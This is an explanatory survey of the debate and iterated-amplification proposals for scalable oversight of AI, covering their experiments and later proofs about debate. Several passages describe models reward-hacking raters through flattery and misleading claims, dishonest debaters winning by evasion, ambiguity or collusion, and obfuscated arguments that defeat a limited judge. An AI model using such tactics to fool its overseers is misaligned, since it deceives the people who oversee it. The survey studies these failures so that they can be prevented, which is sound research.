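# What became of AI safety via debate and iterated amplification after large language models

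## The two 2018 proposals and how to tell whether they survived

In 2018, OpenAI researchers published AI safety via debate and iterated amplification, two methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. In debate, two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, and each earns a reward by winning. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the AI in training, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on such work and for the methods meant to solve it, including these two.

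When the two proposals appeared in 2018, no AI could argue competently in English. The researchers tested debate on images of handwritten digits and amplification on small puzzles about graphs and permutations, and reasoned about how the methods would work beyond those tests. The large language models that came later can argue, split up a question or judge an answer on request. A system built with them can keep one part of a proposal and drop the others, so tracing what became of the two ideas requires knowing their parts.

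### The shared problem

Every machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of its performance that can be used to improve it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no program can score the design of a city's transit system, and no single person can take in enough of the design to judge it. One could build the system and observe the results, but each round of feedback would take about ten years.

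In such cases, developers usually choose a measurable proxy that tends to go along with what they want. User satisfaction might stand in for long-term benefit to society. This causes trouble when a capable system optimizes hard for the proxy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an agent that manipulates its users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) divides the same difficulty into levels. At the lowest, a person can show the AI what to do. At the next, the person cannot do the task but can recognize success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Above that, an answer can look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so someone has to point it out. That criticism may also be wrong, in which case someone has to point out its flaw, and each further round of criticism adds a level.

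Today the difficulty arises mostly in training language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large amount of it, and can afterwards answer questions, write programs or carry on an argument. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, and a separate model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model judges the outputs, and its judgments are the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the examples of matching the answer to a mathematics problem and running a piece of code.

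Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become the dominant way to train reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It doesn't rely on a rater that the model could fool. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it applies only where the output can be verified objectively. A transit plan, for example, has no answer key to check it against. Even where the output can be verified, the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

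Where there is no answer key, the model can exploit the rater's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how models pick up flattery, bragging and misleading claims because the reward signal wrongly favours them. Earning reward through errors in the signal instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use a previous-generation model to judge the next one, so the rater will be weaker than the model it rates by design. The rater may now be a machine, but the problem is the same one that the OpenAI researchers described for people in 2018. Kenton and colleagues expect raters to need the most help with work such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values.

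### Debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount.

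Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

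The judge in this example never hears about the beaches in Bali or the mild summers in Alaska. A complete case for either place would be a huge tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large for anyone to read, and a single debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can be enough if both players are strong, because each will steer toward the weakest part of the other's case. They compare this to Go, where a novice who cannot judge an opening move can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts, and the result is evidence about the moves. The same reasoning explains two rules that would be unusual in a school debate. An agent that switches its answer halfway through loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough even if the others stand.

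The agents learn by self-play, as AlphaZero did at Go and chess, with one network playing both sides. This takes far more games than people can judge, so another model can learn to predict human verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that honesty will be the best strategy for both agents at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium and produce agents about as capable as those trained without safety measures. The rules do not require either agent to lie, so both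 may give the same answer. At the hoped-for equilibrium, each agent tries to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

To try the game without language, the researchers replaced sentences with pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to name a digit from six random non-black pixels (four in another version). The two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. Both announced their digit in advance, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which chose the one of the two digits that fitted better.

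Given six random pixels and no debate, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In six-pixel debates, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison slightly favors debate because the judge chose between two announced digits instead of among ten, but it also counts against debate because the liar tried all nine false digits on each image and scored a win if any of them worked. A closer comparison comes from a version in which the liar announced nothing, the judge chose from all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy still rose, from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four, though the liar did much better than when it had to commit to a digit in advance.

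The players in this experiment did not learn to debate, but chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out thousands of possible continuations before each move. They could also consult the judge while searching. The result therefore applies to the game when both sides play it nearly as well as possible. The experiment did not test whether agents could learn to play that well through self-play.

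The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice pointed to the cat's green eye, Bob might say it was a blade of grass. Alice could answer that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the spot, and Bob would then have to invent something else. The honest player usually won these informal games among colleagues. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, adds that the researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because making up a detailed lie is hard.

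### Iterated amplification

Amplification starts from a different observation, that a person who cannot answer a question may still know how to break it up. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. The person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction and maintenance, and estimating the cost of construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Someone then has to weigh the answers against each other, which requires facts as well as value judgments, such as how much disruption a faster commute is worth.

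Call the person H and the AI in training X. Together they form a system, Amplify(H, X), in which H does the splitting and combining and copies of X answer the subquestions. Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H and X answer a sample of questions together. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, H asks the next, and after a fixed number of these H writes the final answer. The system records every choice that H made.
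2. A second model, H′, learns from the records to predict what H would do, so that the person does not have to be present for every question.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions in the same manner.
4. X learns to go straight from each question to the answer that H′ and X reached together, with no subquestions in between.

The fourth process is distillation, which generally means training one model to reproduce directly what a slower process or another model produces. Once X has improved, Amplify(H, X) improves too, because H now has better helpers, and this gives X a slightly better target to imitate. In Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) denotes a human answering a question with access to a model M. This form of amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

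One of the test puzzles shows how the AI, X, learns to solve harder problems by building on easier ones. X sees a permutation σ of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to a place in the list, and has to say where item x ends up after k applications of the rule, for k up to 63. H can look up a single application. H also knows that σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), which means that the rule can be applied 2k times by applying it k times and then k times more, with one extra application if the number is odd. At first X's answers are useless, and H can manage only two or three applications unaided. X learns to copy those. H can then handle four to seven applications by asking X for two or three, twice, and X learns these as well. The range doubles with each round (8 to 15, then 16 to 31) until it reaches 63. Each doubling loses a little accuracy, because one correct answer at the new level needs several correct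 answers from the level below.

Amplification has no external reward signal. AlphaZero improves in a similar way, by learning to imitate the results of its own slower search, but the rules of the game determine who won. In amplification, the goal exists only in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn that goal while it is becoming competent, instead of becoming competent first and receiving a goal later. Their main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as ten copies beating one by 10%, gives X something to learn from.

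If the process continues long enough, it should produce an agent that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". Christiano had described the ideal form of such a team in 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers every query exactly as that person would if they had the machine to consult. The person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build HCH, but it defines the goal of the training, which is the judgement a person would reach with unlimited help from people who think the same way. Christiano thought it was the best precise account then available of a person's "enlightened judgment", but he admitted that it had plenty of problems and was unsure whether systems built to approximate it would be both capable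 and faithful to the person.

The experiments were much more modest. They used the permutation puzzle and four other tasks: finding the value of a variable from a chain of assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the label attached to a cluster of connected points. On all five, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers, whereas amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, because learning to split a problem is easier than learning to solve it.

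Debate grew out of this work. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving recalled imagining an AI that explains its answers, then another that explains the explanations, and finding the whole stack ridiculous. Then AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, showed how powerful search and self-play could be. If each AI in the stack looked for flaws in the output of the one below, the stack became the kind of two-player game machine learning was already good at.

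In practice, amplification and debate differ most in who finds the revealing subquestion. In amplification, a person has to think of it. Irving gives the example of a group of people assessing a job applicant. None of them means to be racist, but none thinks to ask whether the name at the top of the résumé is swaying them, so the bias can affect every part of the decision however carefully they split it up. In a debate, the opposing agent has a reason to raise the question. But debate also depends more on how strong the agents are. A debater who claims that there are no black swans should lose to an opponent who points to one, but if only one exists and the opponent is too weak to find it, the debater making the false claim wins.

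### What the papers idealized and what they left to experiment

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge of limited power can settle problems far beyond what it could check alone. The analogy assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged both assumptions and devoted a long section of their paper to reasons debate might fail with real people and machines.

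Several of those reasons concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate that follows a single path may never reach the premise on which the judge disagrees with both debaters. People may also be unable to follow the argument. In a thought experiment from "AI safety via debate", the agents argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, and narrow the dispute to one small inference full of unfamiliar words. A careful judge might be able to check that inference by its form alone. The paper predicts that the example will leave readers uneasy, and it should, since the judge has to trust that nothing went wrong as the dispute was narrowed.

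Training could go wrong as well. Two agents might both learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies because neither tells any, and then one could start lying again and win. Training a powerful AI to be as persuasive as possible is also alarming. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but concluded that this would probably be worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to use in the reward, so the agents could collude on a consistent set of lies.

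Jan Leike and colleagues, who proposed a related method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether truth still has an advantage over lies when facts are not easily checked, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The digit experiment could not answer either question, because the debaters could not falsify the pixels they revealed and the judge was a classifier with no convictions to exploit.

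Christiano and colleagues were equally open about the limits of their puzzle experiments. H was a hand-written algorithm that always split questions correctly, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up interesting tasks. Others tested that later, with mixed success. All five puzzles had known answers. X learned by copying, although they expected that important applications would turn the combined answers into a reward and use reinforcement learning. The training questions also had to cover every subquestion that might come up. This was easy to arrange for the puzzles, but somebody would have to work out what those subquestions are for a transit system.

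Both papers called for more evidence. Irving and colleagues asked for natural-language debates with human judges as soon as possible, experiments on moral questions where the judge starts out biased, machine games that imitate the weaknesses of human judges, and theory that allows for fallible judges and limited debaters. They also wanted to know how debate would combine with other safety methods, since it was not meant to make a system robust in unfamiliar situations. For amplification, the obvious experiment was to replace the algorithm with a person. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), said the team had not yet done this but planned to.

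### What language models changed

In May 2018 OpenAI said it was testing debate on images because of the state of language modelling. By March 2019 Irving had described to the Future of Life Institute how one language model would write an answer and then, with its reward flipped, write the counterargument. Until models were good enough, people would have to stand in for the debaters, for example two experts arguing before a judge who did not know their field. Irving had played the honest side in an informal debate of this kind about quantum computing. The judge misunderstood the question early on and nobody corrected the mistake, which made the honest side much harder to defend.

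Language models made most of the stand-ins unnecessary. A debater no longer has to learn English by playing debates, because a developer can ask a model to argue against an answer and it will, more or less well, before any training in debate. In amplification, X, the system Christiano and colleagues trained, began by answering at random. They had guessed that modelling how a person splits up realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, and such models now suggest subquestions when asked.

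Starting from a language model changes the original plan. Amplification was supposed to build an AI's competence and goals together, beginning with small questions a person could answer and working up to large ones. But a language model already has a great deal of competence, and habits picked up from its text and earlier training, before any person has split a question or judged a debate. The method is therefore used to correct an existing AI, when it might have shaped one from the beginning.

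The other change was to the judge. The 2018 designs allowed machines in the human roles, but only as copies of people: a model of the judge's verdicts in debate, and H′ in amplification. A general-purpose language model can judge without first being trained to copy a person, and it is cheap. Kenton and colleagues train one model to play both sides, a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A smaller, publicly available model, which stays unchanged throughout training, judges each exchange eight separate times, and the researchers average its verdicts into a reward. Nobody could pay people to do that across a whole training run. But no person decides who won any of these debates, and in the 2018 proposal the AI was supposed to learn from human verdicts what people want.

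### The five parts

Whether a set-up like that still counts as debate in the 2018 sense depends partly on what one takes a proposal to be. On a strict reading, debate and amplification are specific designs, and the arguments for their safety apply only to those designs. The argument for debate relies on each agent having a reason to expose the other, so it doesn't apply to a system that encourages collusion by rewarding both agents for agreeing, even if the transcripts look like debates. On this reading, one would need to see the whole mechanism working before saying that a proposal survived.

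The people who made the proposals often talked about them more loosely. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the point was to propose a complete algorithm that might in principle solve the whole problem, expect that it usually would not, and then use it as a frame and "fix it as required". The debate paper has a section on variants, including simultaneous moves, different agents at each step, and graded scores in place of a win or a loss. The amplification paper presents supervised learning as one choice among several. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a later programme of debates between AIs under human supervision as having grown as "a fork" of the earlier ideas. If the proposals are read as research programmes, they can lose their original form and still survive. This reading is fair because both papers called for learning from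 experiments, but applied too generously it could count any two chatbots exchanging messages as a descendant.

Each proposal has five parts that could survive without the others: the problem, the structure, the training rule, the human source of judgement and the guarantee. It therefore helps to ask whether each part survived separately.

| Part | Debate keeps it if | Iterated amplification keeps it if |
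|---|---|---|
| Problem | the judge cannot reliably check the answers alone | the person can neither do the whole task nor judge the result |
| Structure | two AIs argue against each other, and each can attack what the other said | a person or model splits the question, and copies of the model answer the pieces |
| Training rule | the AIs learn by self-play from a zero-sum reward that follows the verdict | a model learns from the combined answers and then serves as the helper in the next round |
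| Human source of judgement | people decide who won, or a model trained on their verdicts does | people split questions and combine answers, or a model trained on their choices does |
| Guarantee | there is good reason to think that honesty wins between strong debaters | there is good reason to think that each round stays faithful to what the person would conclude with more help |

Even the experiments of 2018 had only some of these. The digit game had the structure of a debate, but its players searched instead of learning, and its judge was a classifier. The amplification puzzles had the tree of subquestions and the full training loop, but an algorithm took the person's place, and a program could check the answers. Kenton and colleagues come closer than the digit game did to the training rule proposed for debate, but they are further from the proposed human judge.

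The structure is the easiest part to keep, so it is weak evidence of survival when it appears alone. An AI that divides a job among several copies of itself has amplification's tree, but it lacks the training loop if no model learns from the result. Distillation alone is also weak evidence, because training a small model on a large model's answers is common practice and is unrelated to amplification unless the small model then helps produce the next, better set of answers.

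The criterion that judgement come from humans is hardest to apply when a language model acts as judge. RLHF may have shaped the model with people's preferences, but those preferences were about chatbot replies and came from people who never saw a debate. On a strict reading, using such a judge breaks with the proposal, while on a looser one it is a substitution that needs its own defence, such as evidence that the model's verdicts agree with those of careful people on the questions at stake.

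The guarantee was only a hope from the start. Establishing it for debate would require either a proof whose assumptions real judges and debaters can meet, or repeated experiments in which skilled liars lose. Establishing it for amplification would require some assurance that small errors, and small departures from what the person would have wanted, do not build up over many rounds as they did slightly in the permutation puzzle. The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power turned out to matter a good deal, because later work on debate identified obfuscated arguments, which are long, wrong arguments whose flaw neither side can find with the computing power available.

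## What the proofs about debate establish

The 2018 argument for debate borrowed from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a fast algorithm and showed that a debate between players with unlimited computing power could settle a very large class of questions. Most of the theory since then has been about how that result changes when the debaters' computing power is also limited.

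### Debate, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm is fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer unaided. NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. For example, it may take a very long time to find a way to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table, but a finished seating plan is easy to check. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. P and NP both lie inside PSPACE, and most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

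Irving and colleagues matched these classes to their levels of supervision. If the AI copies the judge's answers, supervision covers P. If the judge checks an answer and evidence from a single AI, supervision covers NP. Each further round of criticism extends the coverage, and debate covers all of PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

The proof uses a standard fact about PSPACE, which is that every question in it translates into a formula where "there is" and "for every" take turns. Three variables, each either 0 or 1, are enough to show how such a formula becomes a debate:

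*There is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x = 1 or y = 1) and (y ≠ z).*

Alice claims that the formula is true, and Bob claims that it is false. Alice chooses the values that follow "there is", and Bob chooses the value that follows "for every". Alice opens with x = 1, Bob picks y = 0, and Alice answers z = 1. The judge substitutes the three numbers, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had picked y = 1, Alice would have answered z = 0 and still won. If Alice had opened with x = 0, Bob would have replied y = 0 and won. Now suppose z comes before y in the formula, so that Alice has to commit to both x and z before Bob moves. The rewritten formula is false, and Bob can always win by setting y equal to z, which violates the second condition whatever Alice chose.

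The judge checks one of the eight possible combinations in each debate. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the judge would still check only one, after 100 moves.

Irving and colleagues also give an example that looks more like an argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again points to the false part, and after about 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test that number for primality. Bob has the hard job of knowing, at every split, which half has a false count.

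Irving and colleagues expected amplification to be about as powerful as debate in theory. PSPACE can also be defined as the class of questions that a computer can answer by splitting them into subquestions, splitting those again, and so on to polynomial depth, which is how amplification's tree works. However, debate can work with a shallower tree. If a person can compare any two vacation destinations, a debate of two moves finds the best one, because Bob can rebut any other answer by naming a better destination. In amplification, the person has to build up the answer from pairwise comparisons, so the depth of the tree grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

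Nobody expected a trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE, but Irving and colleagues took the result as a sign that debate might be limited only by the models' strength and the quality of their training, rather than by the judge.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued over physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win. They gave evasive answers, or made an ambiguous statement early on and settled its meaning later, when they knew which meaning would help. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each trick. Against ambiguity they introduced cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement, answers the opponent's questions without knowing how the debate has gone since. In theory, this rule extended the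 range of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the evidence for a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

No change to the rules stopped the obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano described how to construct one. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They then support that claim with another of the same kind, repeating this step many times. Eventually, the debater either is defending something that happens to be true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

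Suppose a liar's argument has 1,024 steps, every step has to hold, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is. The honest debater has to choose which half of the argument to attack, then which half of that half, and so on, ten times in all. By guessing, the debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the judge inspects a sound step and sides with the liar.

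Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not help. If the honest debater presents a correct argument of 1,024 steps, the liar can reply that it surely contains a mistake. The judge again inspects one step and finds it sound. A judge shown an argument with one flawed step sees the same thing, except in the rare debate that lands on the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. The liar claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. RSA encryption is secure only if such factoring is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a careful judge.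 The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test, so failing to find the liar's mistake is only weak evidence that the liar is right.

The physics problems were more worrying because, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every one of them allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim at the bottom of the tree.

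The 2018 result doesn't hold for any debater that could exist, because its proof gives Bob unlimited computing power. He needs that power to win the prime-counting debate, where he must always know which half contains the lie. A limited Bob can be certain that Alice is lying and still lose because he can't find the lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may make random choices and accept a small chance of error. The checking can use the debaters' computing power, so debate might still verify arguments too long for people to read, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

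Barnes and Christiano had no solution to the problem, and thought it limited amplification too. They did say that a judge could still trust arguments short enough to search for errors, and arguments that are wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. The later protocols build on these two exceptions.

### Writing everything down

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters work in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this method avoids obfuscation by not using recursion. A debater has to write out the entire argument, down to steps that a person can judge, rather than rest a claim on subclaims and wait to see which of them the opponent attacks. An opponent with comparable computing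 power can then check the argument and point to an error, and the person may need to rule on only one step.

The protocol assumes that such an argument exists and that the debaters can feasibly produce it. If so, it guarantees that an honest debater can win without superhuman computing power. But it gives up the brevity that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the task to that of a programmer who has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

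A person may be unable to check a whole computation even when the AI found the answer easily. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes between the form of a computation that an AI can judge and the form that a person can judge. The human version may be only polynomially longer, but if the length grows with the square, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for the person. A debate about such a computation has to skip most of the steps, which makes obfuscation possible.

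### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, brings recursion back. Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and claims that Bob's probability for it is either too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the last level a human judgement replaces the estimates. Alice earns a reward only if she named the direction of Bob's error correctly. The reward is proportional to the size of the error, and Bob loses the same amount.

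Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says this and gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice must then show that one of these estimates is badly off. The subclaim Alice picks will probably be true, but Bob already rated it 90% likely, so Alice gains little. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, Bob's error shrinks to about 1%, and Bob has defeated the argument without finding the mistake.

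This also works against some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true but the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can express the same small doubts, and Alice has just as little to gain by disputing them. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that small doubts don't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. They require this at every split. For ten subclaims that all have to hold, ρ is 10. If the conclusion instead rests on a majority vote among drug studies, and two thirds of them find that the drug works, ρ is 4, because a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

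The guarantee sets a lower and an upper limit on Alice's average payoff. In a tree with d levels, if Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is stable, honesty earns Alice at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions answered correctly, plus a small error. Alice can therefore raise the payoff only by being right more often. The upper limit applies even when the argument is unstable and the subclaims are impossible to solve, so failures lower Alice's payoff rather than reward wrong answers. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked.

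Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept several limitations to get this result. The guarantee for Bob is an average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on some of them. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and needs somewhat more computation than Alice uses. The bound on that extra computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, which limits Alice to a handful of subclaims per split. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

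### Checking at random

The same three people and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that has carried out a research project in quantitative social science. One claim in the AI's paper is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everybody agrees to accept this claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption. Alice defends the claim and Bob tries to catch Alice lying.

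Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the assumption. If the claim that most of the papers support it is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly better than 1 in 4, of landing on a lie. Alice then has to defend her claim about that paper in the next round by splitting it into further subclaims.

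Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false report could reverse the majority, and a random check would find it only 1 time in 50. The protocol doesn't allow arguments this fragile, so Alice loses as soon as Bob points out that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual papers, even if her count was honest.

Li and colleagues apply this to any way of combining subclaims by using a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, and every set of Alice's answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the number ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 out of 99, each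 of the 50 gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

Bob picks a subclaim at random with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her false answers would reverse it, so the false answers form one of the sets just described. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following the lie through d levels to a human judgement. One debate is unlikely to catch Alice, so the number of debates Bob needs grows with ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, and about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would have to check 99³, or nearly a million, subclaims at the third level.

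The protocol assumes that Alice can find an argument with a low ρ at every split and can answer all the argument's subclaims. The protocol's guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each individual question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best policy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

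Like prover-estimator debate, it doesn't handle fragile arguments, and many important arguments are fragile. In the argument with 1,024 steps, each claim splits into two halves that both have to hold, so ρ is 2. With ten levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, so Bob would need to repeat the debate about as many times as there are steps to check. Mathematical proofs usually have this form, and so do programs that one bug can break.

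Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different, then a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 levels and 90% reliability, that comes to 52. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates with the judge and can see the whole tree. A checker that consults fewer judgements would too often overlook some set of them that, if changed, would reverse the conclusion.

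The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can question but cannot look inside. Complexity theorists have overcome similar limits by using the internal structure of a computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would more or less require reading the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way would help.

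In effect, this confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. A debate between limited debaters can settle arguments that are small or robust, and within this framework the extra computation needed for other arguments is unavoidable. It is still disputed how much this excludes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that when human judgement is fuzzy, people should distrust an argument that fails if one imprecise part is slightly wrong. They suggest that a programmer could supply overlapping tests, so that confidence in the code doesn't depend on any single one. This is reasonable, but it changes what Alice proves. Overlapping tests can show that the code very probably works, but they might all miss a deliberate backdoor in a single line.

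### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. The paper proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge also gets some fixed advice for each length of question. So if an efficient debate can decide a problem, the judge can decide it by reading very little.

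The method is a form of cross-examination. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have carried out to reach a verdict, one elementary operation at a time. Bob either accepts it or names one operation Alice got wrong. The judge reads the location Bob names, then the operation's two inputs and output, and checks that the output follows from the inputs. If the computation has m operations, Bob's message takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly helps, because a question that depends on all n of its bits still requires the judge to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

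According to the paper, the judge reads about 20 bits when the question is a million bits long. This is the theoretical minimum for a question in which every bit matters, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The method can require the judge to read more, but the number is still very small. If the judge's own computation would have taken a trillion operations, the judge reads about 43 bits.

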